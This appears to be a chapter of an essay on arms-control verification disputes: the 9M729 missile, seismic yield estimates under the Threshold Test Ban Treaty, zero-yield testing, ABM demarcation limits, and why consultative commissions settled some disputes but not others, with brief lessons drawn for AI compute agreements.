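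Russia had a similar interest in escaping the limits. Its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China, according to Gates's memoir. Later that year Russia, with American support, proposed at the United Nations that other countries join the treaty, but none did.

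### The missile in Ukraine

On 31 October 2025, Reuters reported that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, had said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country (*Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*, The Star, 2025). A military source said that one launched on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 km. The missile killed four people in the village of Lapaiivka, near Lviv in western Ukraine.

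The Moscow Times (2025) reported that another senior Ukrainian official had counted 23 launches since 21 August. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times* reported that the official also counted two in 2022. Reuters reviewed pictures of debris from Lapaiivka in which two fragments bore the marking 9M729, though the analysts it consulted did not consider the results definitive. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov neither confirmed nor denied the report and referred questions to the defence ministry, according to Dawn's *Kremlin refers questions to defence ministry on Russian missile strikes on Ukraine* (2025).

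A flight of 1,200 km would be two and a half times the range Russia had stated. It would make the missile intermediate-range under the treaty, which set the threshold at 1,000 km. The distance is well within Hoffmann's estimate and below the 2,500 km that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives for the missile. But the distance and the count come from officials of a country at war with Russia, and the published evidence consists mainly of marked fragments.

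Even a fully documented flight would not show how far the missile flew before 2015 or what launcher fired it then. The treaty had ended six years before the flight, and Russia could since have given the missile a larger tank or a better engine without violating it. The flight would still make Russia's account much less likely, because Matveevskiy had attributed the missile's extra length to the warhead and guidance system. Russia would have to explain where it then found room for more than twice the fuel. The two reported launches in 2022 would have left less time for a redesign, but the reports give no distance for either.

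### A dispute about facts

The dispute over the 9M729 was mainly factual. Complete flight records and an examination of the fuel tank would have settled nearly all of it. Russia said that the missile could not fly more than 500 km. It did not claim that the treaty permitted a ground-launched cruise missile with a longer range, or that flying such a missile a shorter distance made it lawful. American officials insisted that their finding was "not based on a misunderstanding".

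Russia has since relied on the same type rule. When it ended its own moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in August 2025, it complained about a ballistic missile that the United States had tested beyond 499 km in October 2021. The missile is launched from HIMARS, a truck that many armies use for shorter-range rockets. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, Russia argued that under the former treaty this test would have brought all HIMARS launchers under the ban. The United States had applied the rule to the 9M729's launchers in the same way.

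Even if Russia had admitted the long flights, the two sides could still have disputed the treaty's text. Russia might have said that the flights involved a naval missile related to the 9M729 but of a different type, and the two sides would then have had to agree on how much two missiles must differ to count as different types. It might also have said that it originally meant the 9M729 for ships and later decided to put it on trucks. Paragraph 11 does not specify when a party must have formed its intention, or whether a later change makes the earlier tests unlawful. The negotiators could have avoided much of this by requiring each party to give notice before each long flight from land and declare which missile was flying. Russia's own declaration would then have shown that a later launch of the same missile from a truck was a breach.

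## Numerical limits and uncertain measurement

The dispute over the 9M729 persisted because each government withheld evidence. A numerical limit can also cause a dispute when both governments have good records of an event but cannot measure it precisely enough to tell whether it exceeded the limit. This happened under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT and roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

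Negotiators chose the figure with little regard for how easily it could be measured. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the American offer because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, but they put no figure on "slight". Both sides observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to the treaty until 1990.

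### From seismic signal to yield

Each side relied on seismometers outside the other's territory. An underground explosion sends out P waves, which compress and stretch the rock as they pass and can travel right through the Earth. Seismologists measure the height of the wave at many stations, correct it for distance and average the results into a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means a wave ten times as high. They then convert the magnitude m into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula of this form:

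m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. The United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada and of French tests in the Sahara, but not of those at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Hot rock deep below Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the cooler rock below Semipalatinsk lets more through, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a formula for each site, and the last column is calculated from these formulas.

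| Test site | Formula | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y) | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y) | 6.08 |

If the Soviet Union exploded exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk and an American analyst put the resulting magnitude of 6.08 into the Nevada formula, the estimated yield would be about 470 kilotons. A lawful test would appear to be about three times the limit. An uncorrected difference of d magnitude units multiplies the inferred yield by 10 to the power d/b, where b is the increase in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, put the difference between the sites at 0.3 to 0.4 units. With b at 0.75, that inflates the inferred yield by a factor of 2.5 to 3.4.

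American scientists had reason to expect this before the treaty existed. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device, Longshot, on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons. Other evidence came from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and largely bypass the hot rock. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, by two government scientists, Evernden and Marsh (1987), compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the P waves implied yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves did. Subtracting about 0.45 from the P-wave magnitudes at Semipalatinsk and 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet site in the Arctic, brought the two sets of yields into agreement.

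### The charge of "likely" violation

In April 1976 the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its figures needed a correction for the difference between the test sites. But they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure they did not underestimate Soviet bombs.

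That caution is sensible in military planning, where underrating an opponent's weapons can be the worse mistake, but it is a poor basis for an accusation because it makes lawful tests near the limit look like breaches. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2 units. By their formula for Nevada, a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2 would be about 630 kilotons with no correction, 355 with the official one and 175 with their own. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the government raised its correction several times during the following decade, but in March 1987 Reagan still told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty.

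The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting the Soviet Union. It pointed out that most of the tests that seemed too large had taken place in the Shagan River area of the Semipalatinsk site. Soviet cheating there would explain the clustering, but so would the Soviet Union setting off its largest lawful tests in an area whose rock carried P waves well. The suspicion about Carter's motives is hard to reconcile with the Longshot result, which was 12 years old when the reviewers accepted a correction.

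The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above 150 kilotons. When its analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Van der Vink directed that study before he wrote his article with Paine, so the two works are not independent. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in defending Soviet compliance, also concluded that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

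The evidence ruled out the enormous Soviet breaches that the uncorrected figures implied, but small ones remained possible. Even with their larger correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons for the five largest explosions at Semipalatinsk. They thought a slightly larger correction or small errors in the formula could explain the excess, but they allowed that the tests might really have been somewhat above the 150-kiloton limit.

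### Errors around a threshold

American officials described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that for a 150-kiloton test, 95 per cent of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. This was possible but very unlikely. Van der Vink and Paine put the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less at under one in 40.

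A government planning to cheat could not count on such luck. If the errors are random and independent, a 200-kiloton test has roughly a one in five chance of reading below 150, and the chance that five such tests all do so is less than one in 2,000. Under the same assumption, an honest government that tests right up to the limit will see about half of its tests read above 150, and the chance that none of ten tests does so is about one in 1,000. An accuser who treats every best estimate above the limit as a breach will therefore almost certainly find one. For the same reason, a ceiling on the computing used to train AI models would need a margin for measurement error.

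Repeating and averaging measurements reduces random error but not systematic error, which shifts every measurement in the same direction. Combining three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, reduces the random uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. But if all three rely on a formula from the wrong site, the average will be precise but wrong. Correcting systematic error requires calibration, which means measuring some explosions of known yield at the site itself.

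The treaty's original protocol addressed this by requiring each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two tests for each distinct testing area, but only once both had ratified. Senators withheld their consent partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, and the delay denied American seismologists the data that would have improved their measurements. The exchange would not have satisfied everyone, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's declared yields.

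In June 1988 General William Burns, who led the American delegation at the ABM Treaty review two months later, told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". He treated the lack of proof of Soviet compliance as evidence of a violation, the same presumption the administration had applied to the Krasnoyarsk radar.

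### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with an American method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. Analysts infer the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed accuracy to a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But for yields near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

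In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The first test was in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test's yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The State Department called the test "in conformity" with the treaty, and the American ambassador to the testing talks said its yield was clearly below the threshold. TASS, the Soviet news agency, noted that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned.

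The American explanation was reasonable, because a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 could give a reading of 163 for a true yield of 140. But the administration had not made the same allowance for Soviet tests when their readings were too high.

In the experiment at Semipalatinsk, American scientists measured the yield of an explosion at the Soviet test site on the spot, giving the United States a measurement it had lacked since 1974. The Soviet Union also handed over the yields of five earlier tests. Washington refused to publish any of these figures, although Soviet officials said they had no objection. Outside scientists had to rely on a list of yields in a Soviet journal. For four of the listed tests, records from a Norwegian seismic station agreed with the stated yields to within a factor of 1.3, as good as the accuracy the administration claimed for CORRTEX.

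The George H. W. Bush administration then softened the accusation. Its first report on Soviet compliance, in February 1990, dropped "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. The two governments agreed on new protocols that allowed measurement at the test site, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, several weeks before the treaty entered into force, so the new procedures were never used to monitor a Soviet explosion.

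Van der Vink and Paine believe the argument about accuracy was largely a pretext. CORRTEX works only if the testing country lets foreigners prepare the site, so it cannot catch secret tests. They think the administration, which opposed a complete ban, promoted CORRTEX to delay one. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded the method's limitations as virtues for that reason. His remark supports their account of the motive, though a government with a political motive can also be sincerely worried about measurement.

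### A limit of zero

A complete ban spares the parties from arguing about whether a test was slightly too large. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It is not in force because it still needs ratification by nine states, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. All three had declared moratoriums on testing, and the United States has accused China and Russia of breaking theirs.

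The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". The United States takes "zero yield" to mean that an experiment breaks the ban if it produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however brief. This standard prohibits hydronuclear tests, in which a chain reaction starts but may release less energy than the chemical explosive around it. It allows experiments in which weapons scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives to study how it behaves, as long as the metal cannot sustain a chain reaction, even though some atoms still split and release nuclear energy.

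During the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to keep the right to conduct small tests. The United States proposed allowing tests equivalent to about four pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT, and others wanted a much higher limit, before they all gave up the idea. Russian officials told their parliament in 2000 that hydronuclear tests would contradict the treaty. The public record therefore favours the American reading, although the negotiators could have written it into the text.

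In May 2019 General Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When his audience pressed him, he spoke of Russia's capability to conduct such tests. Two weeks later his agency said that Russia had carried out tests that produced nuclear yield, but gave no dates or sizes. Russia denied this. The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is setting up the treaty's monitoring network, said that its stations had detected nothing unusual.

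The State Department repeated the charge against Russia in 2020 and raised concerns about China. It cited heavy activity at the Lop Nur test site and interruptions in data from monitoring stations in China. Beijing rejected the suggestion, and the CTBTO said the data had been arriving normally since the previous August. Neither the activity nor the interruptions could show that China had set off a nuclear explosion.

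President Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would test its own nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a few days later he said that Russia and China were testing in secret. Both governments denied it. In February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a test with a nuclear yield on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests of hundreds of tons. He also said that China had used decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle its seismic signal. China called the accusation unfounded.

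The CTBTO first replied that its network had detected no event on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Another State Department official then pointed to a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan and said it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. The CTBTO confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. It said they were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which its network can reliably detect a nuclear test, and that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from those data alone.

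One such magnitude establishes little about an explosion's yield. The Semipalatinsk formula converts 2.75 to a yield of about 5 tonnes. But Khalturin and colleagues put a 5-kiloton explosion fully decoupled by a cavity at magnitude 3 to 3.5, whereas the formula gives 5.0 for the same yield in solid rock. If a cavity had reduced the 2020 event's magnitude by 1.5 units, the yield would have been about 500 tonnes, a hundred times as much. These figures are very rough because seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions at another site.

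Under a limit of zero, the difference between 5 and 500 tonnes has no legal importance. The dispute is about whether the event was nuclear, which cannot be determined from its seismic magnitude. Khalturin and colleagues found no systematic difference in how efficiently chemical and nuclear explosions can generate seismic waves. They noted that industrial countries set off thousands of chemical blasts above 100 tonnes each year, though most produce weak signals because miners fire many small charges in sequence.

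The Office of Technology Assessment recognised in 1988 that under any complete ban, seismometers could not confidently monitor a range of very small explosions. It thought a ban might still be worthwhile if undetected tests of that size mattered less than the treaty's benefits. A hydronuclear test of 1.8 kg is well within that range, more than 200,000 times smaller than the CTBTO's 500 tonnes. When the network detects nothing, that is therefore good evidence that no large test took place, but almost no evidence against tiny ones. The treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force.

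Russia and China have denied the tests, and neither has publicly claimed that the treaty permits them, so the dispute has so far been about whether the tests happened. If evidence of a hydronuclear test emerged, the accused government could argue that the experiment was too small to be an explosion, because the treaty does not define the term. The lack of a definition also leaves Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" unclear, because the United States could match a test of a few kilograms or one of several hundred tonnes, and the public evidence does not show which, if either, took place.

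### Speed limits for missile defences

In the 1990s the parties to the ABM Treaty tried to settle a dispute over its wording by agreeing numerical limits. The treaty did not limit theatre defences, which protect troops or allies against shorter-range missiles. But Article VI barred the parties from giving these systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or testing them "in an ABM mode". It defined neither phrase. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States began to develop faster interceptors that might have had some ability to stop a strategic missile.

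The parties to the ABM Treaty could not easily define the range at which a missile became "strategic". The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* traces the lowest figure, 1,400 km, to the SS-N-5, a Soviet submarine missile that the two sides had counted as strategic in 1972. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 km. If 1,400 km marked the boundary, the treaty would have applied to a defence against the Chinese missile.

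The Pentagon had long used its own boundary. *Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Greenburg, 1995) explains that the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told the Senate in 1972 that a target faster than 2 km per second or higher than 40 km would have the flight characteristics of a strategic missile. The height limit helped American officials judge whether Soviet air defences had crossed into missile defence, and the speed limit guided the design of what became the Patriot interceptor. These limits, known as the "Foster Box", were internal guidance that the United States had never officially discussed with the Soviet Union. A classified 1978 statement gave both parties criteria for what counted as testing "in an ABM mode", but doubt about the newer systems remained.

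In the negotiations, the United States wanted to count an interceptor as strategic only if a test had shown it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second. Russia wanted to reduce the target speed limit to 3 km per second and apply the same limit to the speed of the interceptors. It also objected to relying on tests, because an American system might be able to stop Russian missiles without having been tested against one.

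The agreements that the United States and Russia signed with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine on 26 September 1997 divided theatre missile interceptors by speed. Interceptors with a demonstrated speed of no more than 3 km per second would automatically comply with the ABM Treaty if their test targets flew no faster than 5 km per second and no farther than 3,500 km. Faster interceptors had to respect the same limits on targets, and the parties could not base them in space. The threshold of 3 km per second was just above the speed of the interceptor in the US Army's most advanced project, which reportedly flew at about 2.8 km per second. Like the 150-kiloton limit of 1974, the threshold suited an existing weapon programme.

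Russia was worried about interceptors faster than 3 km per second, and the agreements left each party to judge whether its own interceptors of this kind complied with Article VI. The United States had already judged its fast naval interceptor compliant. The parties promised to discuss any concerns. The Clinton administration insisted that this promise gave Russia no veto, while some Russian observers thought both sides had to agree before the United States could deploy such a system. The parties also promised that their theatre defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces, but they did not define the phrase.

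The numerical limit for slower interceptors also left some doubt, because it applied to the speed an interceptor had demonstrated, and a party could in principle have tested a missile below its full speed. The agreements reduced this risk by requiring notice of certain tests and yearly exchanges of technical data on the more advanced systems, including the highest speed their interceptors had reached.

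The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2000 that Clinton had promised to submit the agreements to the Senate but had not yet done so. Many Republicans in Congress opposed them because they wanted fewer limits on missile defence, or none. Clinton left office without submitting the agreements, and they never took effect. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002.

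## Why consultation did not settle the disputes

The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss problems with the treaty, and negotiators worked out the 1997 agreements on missile defence there. The INF Treaty had a similar body, the Special Verification Commission. American officials raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the first and the 9M729 missile in the second, and neither commission settled its dispute. The Soviet Union eventually agreed to dismantle the radar, but the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty over the missile.

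### Two commissions without power to decide

Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the two governments used the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance and any situation that seemed ambiguous. Each could also volunteer information there to reassure the other. The founding text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding*, also made the commission responsible for the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles. The delegates normally met in Geneva twice a year, for up to three weeks and without a fixed agenda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting*. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, in the same newspaper, describes delegations of senior military officers, diplomats, scientists and intelligence officials from each side, who generally kept the proceedings secret by mutual agreement.

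Neither commission could rule on a complaint or enforce a remedy. Podvig and Woolf (2019) describe in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* how each government analysed the evidence and decided for itself whether the other had complied. If either delegation withheld its consent to a proposed solution, the commission reached no result.

This arrangement suited a government willing to change its behaviour but not to admit fault. In 1973 and 1974 the United States noticed a Soviet air defence radar operating during tests of long-range missiles, which suggested that Soviet engineers were testing the radar for missile defence. American delegates raised the matter in the commission. Soviet delegates denied a breach, but the State Department told the Senate in 1978 that the activity had stopped soon afterwards. The CIA's declassified paper *Standing Consultative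 Commission (SCC)* concluded that the commission was useful for removing ambiguities.

The Special Verification Commission first met on 6 June 1988, five days after the INF Treaty took effect. The treaty did not specify the commission's procedures, so the delegates wrote their own. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two chief delegates took turns presiding and could set up working groups of experts. Their discussions were confidential, but documents recording the results were public unless both sides agreed otherwise. The commission's main product was a memorandum of December 1989 that covered the practical details of inspections, including housing and meals for the inspectors.

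The INF commission had no regular timetable. The treaty, as quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), required the parties to meet "if either Party so requests". Inspections ended in 2001, and after a session in October 2003 neither party requested another for 13 years.

### Krasnoyarsk and the 1988 review

The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the ABM Treaty's commission in 1983, the year a satellite found it. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, writes that the commission had been particularly active under Carter, but that Reagan's first administration played down its role and public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. Podvig and Woolf note that the accusation about the radar became public soon after Reagan announced SDI, and that evidence of Soviet cheating gave Reagan an argument against domestic critics who wanted to protect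 the treaty from SDI.

The confidential talks made some progress on the facts. According to Podvig and Woolf, who cite an interview with Soviet delegate Viktor Koltunov, Soviet representatives conceded in the commission that the radar would be poorly suited to tracking objects in space. This concession undermined their government's main defence, but Soviet officials could keep using that defence in public because the talks were secret. The Soviet side also proposed a definition of the national "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk.

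The treaty also required a review every five years, and the third took place in Geneva from 24 to 31 August 1988. An American official expected both sides to spend the first formal session attacking each other "for the record". The real bargaining took place over lunches between the heads of delegation, Burns and Karpov, which a State Department history reconstructs from White House messages. At the first lunch, after Burns showed no interest in his proposals to modify the radar, Karpov said that the Soviet Union might have to take the first step and destroy it. In return he wanted a joint statement that both sides were satisfied with the ABM Treaty. Such a statement would have been awkward for an American administration that claimed a legal right to test new weapons in space.

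Three days later Karpov asked that if his government did move, the United States should not "rub its nose in it". But on 30 August he said he had no instructions to agree to the radar's destruction and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. Burns refused to sign any joint statement without a firm commitment to take the radar down. The review ended the next day with a unilateral American statement accusing the Soviet Union of attaching unacceptable demands to any correction.

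Karpov described the eventual solution a year before Shevardnadze accepted it. Karpov could suggest it at the talks without committing his government, but only the leadership in Moscow could overrule the opponents he mentioned.

### A late start on the 9M729

The United States first complained to Russia about a cruise missile in May 2013, through ordinary diplomatic channels, but did not request a meeting of the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission until October 2016. The commission held its 30th session in Geneva on 15 and 16 November, with delegations from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016). Both sides presented their complaints and made no progress. Russia apparently began deploying the missile the next month, according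 to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

The commission met again from 12 to 14 December 2017. The participants agreed that the treaty remained important and that they would work to preserve and strengthen it, but Russia still denied having tested the missile to a prohibited range. An opinion article in The Moscow Times the following month suggested that the commission agree on procedures for showing a 9M729 to American experts, who could check features such as the size of its fuel tank. Russia did not offer such a demonstration until January 2019, after Washington had issued its ultimatum.

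Podvig and Woolf think the late use of the commission and the piecemeal release of information made the dispute harder to resolve. They also report that the Obama administration apparently would not hold detailed talks until Russia admitted a violation, even an inadvertent one, and committed to correcting it. Under this condition, Russia could not quietly change course as the Soviet Union had done with its air defence radar in the 1970s. Russian leaders replied that they did not know what Washington was complaining about or what would satisfy it. The first claim was probably untrue, since Podvig and Woolf consider it "virtually certain" that Russia could identify the missile from what it had been told.

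*The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019) criticises the delay for a different reason, arguing that years of quiet diplomacy may have persuaded Moscow that the United States was reluctant to impose consequences. Nobody can show that an earlier session would have succeeded. But in 2013 Russia was still testing the missile, so a settlement then would not have required it to destroy several battalions of deployed missiles.

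### Two disputes of about six years

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | July 1983 | 2008, though not yet identified as a ground-launched missile |
| First private complaint | 1983 | May 2013 |
| First formal public charge | January 1984 | July 2014 |
| Response | Denial from 1983; admission in September 1989 | Denial from 2013; no admission |
| Outcome | Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar, September 1989 | End of the treaty, August 2019 |
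| Time from detection to outcome | 6 years 2 months | About 11 years |
| Time from public charge to outcome | 5 years 8 months | 5 years |

The INF case took longer overall because the United States waited about five years before complaining to Russia. Counted from the first complaint, each dispute lasted about six years, so the length of the talks does not explain why only one ended in a return to compliance. Neither treaty set a deadline for its commission. An AI agreement would need one, because a government that had paused its own work could hardly wait six years for an answer.

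### Four explanations for the different outcomes

The INF Treaty was clearer than the ABM Treaty, yet only the ABM Treaty dispute ended with the breach corrected, so the clarity of the text does not explain the difference in outcome. The INF Treaty's clear wording limited the argument over the 9M729 missile to the facts, but it gave Russia no reason to admit them. Podvig and Woolf consider the treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range "rather vague". That vagueness made the alleged breach harder to prove, but it would not have made a breach lawful.

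The quality of the public evidence differed much more. The United States could describe the Krasnoyarsk radar's location and orientation without revealing much about its own sensors, and visitors could confirm both. But according to Podvig and Woolf, it never gave Russia or the public its evidence that the missiles fired from fixed and mobile launchers were identical, although it shared that evidence with some NATO allies. They believe the strength of the evidence about the radar helped bring about the Soviet admission. That evidence cannot have been enough on its own, because Soviet officials had privately conceded the breach nearly three years earlier. Russia did not need American data to learn how far its own missile could fly, so publishing the missile evidence would mainly have helped other governments decide whom to believe.

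Supporters of arms control largely agreed that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty. Krepon recalled in Arms Control Wonk that Paul Warnke, Carter's former arms control director, told Congress so. Robert McNamara, George Kennan, McGeorge Bundy and Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, wrote the same. Soviet officials therefore could not expect a friendlier administration to drop the matter. But supporters of arms control also backed the charge that the 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty. The Obama administration made the charge even though it wanted to preserve the treaty, and all the NATO allies had endorsed it by December 2018. Such agreement may be useful in any dispute, but because it was present in both cases, it does not explain why the outcomes differed.

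Of the four explanations, the best is that the outcome depended on whether both governments still wanted the agreement. Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons. American officials reportedly told the Soviet side that concluding one, or getting the Senate's consent to it, would be difficult while the radar stood. The Reagan administration disliked the ABM Treaty's limits on SDI, but it stayed in the treaty and kept negotiating. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush, promising that the radar would come down.

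Russian leaders had doubted the value of the INF Treaty long before the United States accused them of breaking it. Anderson and Nelson report that Moscow asked Washington whether they could abandon it together, and Washington declined. Krepon suspects that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away in 1987, though he calls this speculation. The Trump administration saw a use for the banned missiles against China. Topychkanov and colleagues judge that by the end of 2018 both parties seemed inclined to let the treaty collapse.

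This explanation risks circular reasoning, because after a treaty fails it is easy to conclude that its parties did not want it. In the INF case, the evidence of Russian reluctance predates the accusation, which makes the explanation more credible. A third case, under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), also supports it. START barred each side from adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required any new type to be substantially different. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24, although the two missiles were essentially identical.

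Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably an important one, because Russia could deploy hundreds more warheads. But the United States apparently chose not to pursue it. In the treaty's commission, the two sides agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher distinctively and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container, so that inspectors could tell it from a Topol-M. The text was strict and both sides knew the facts, yet no public dispute followed because neither government wanted one. The treaty also had only two years left, which made a compromise easier.

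How much a state had to give up to return to compliance may also have mattered. The Soviet Union gave up one unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk, a site it had chosen to save money. Russia would have had to destroy a working missile that its armed forces had begun to deploy. There are too few cases to separate this effect from Russia's declining interest in the treaty.

### Managing disputes or enforcing treaties

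The two outcomes bear on a long-running disagreement about why states break agreements. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes, a former State Department legal adviser, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most noncompliance to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity to do what was promised, or the time that large changes take. Because sanctions are costly and governments seldom use them, the Chayeses recommended managing compliance through openness, consultation and persuasion.

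They did not think consultation was always enough. In a passage that Anderson and Nelson quote, they wrote that a treaty's own consultative body should be "the forum of first choice". But they accepted that stronger action, including a formal charge, could be justified if a reasonable period passed without a solution and the violation seemed "clear and deliberate". The United States reversed this order in the INF dispute, making its formal charge more than two years before it used the commission.

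Their account of ambiguity fits the dispute over the American radar at Thule, where both sides knew the facts and each had a reasonable reading of the text. It fits the disputes over Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729 missile less well. Soviet leaders chose the site at Krasnoyarsk with a cover story available, and if the American account is right, Russia arranged the missile's tests to hide what it was doing. Better consultation can clear up misunderstandings, but these two disputes probably involved little misunderstanding.

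George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the Chayeses in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states keep most of their treaties but thought this reflected the kind of treaties states sign. Many agreements are shallow, meaning that they require little beyond what the parties would have done anyway, so governments have little to gain by breaking them. A deeper agreement requires a larger sacrifice, which increases the temptation to cheat. The parties will keep it only if they expect a correspondingly larger penalty for breaking it.

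Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had asked in *After Detection—What?* (1961) who would impose such a penalty. He argued that detection does not deter a government unless it expects to lose by being caught. The victim of a violation may be slow to act, because rearming is expensive and voters and allies may prefer to doubt the evidence. He cited Britain's hesitant response to German rearmament in the 1930s.

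These two arguments can be combined in a simple inequality. Suppose a government would gain G by cheating, the chance that its rival detects the cheating is d, the chance that the rival then acts is r, and the action would cost the cheat L. Cheating does not pay if:

d × r × L > G

If satellites would detect 90 per cent of violations but the rival would act on only one finding in three, a violation would have a 30 per cent chance of being penalised, and the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain to deter cheating. Better sensors could raise the detection rate only from 90 to 100 per cent, so the rival could deter cheating far more by acting on more of its findings.

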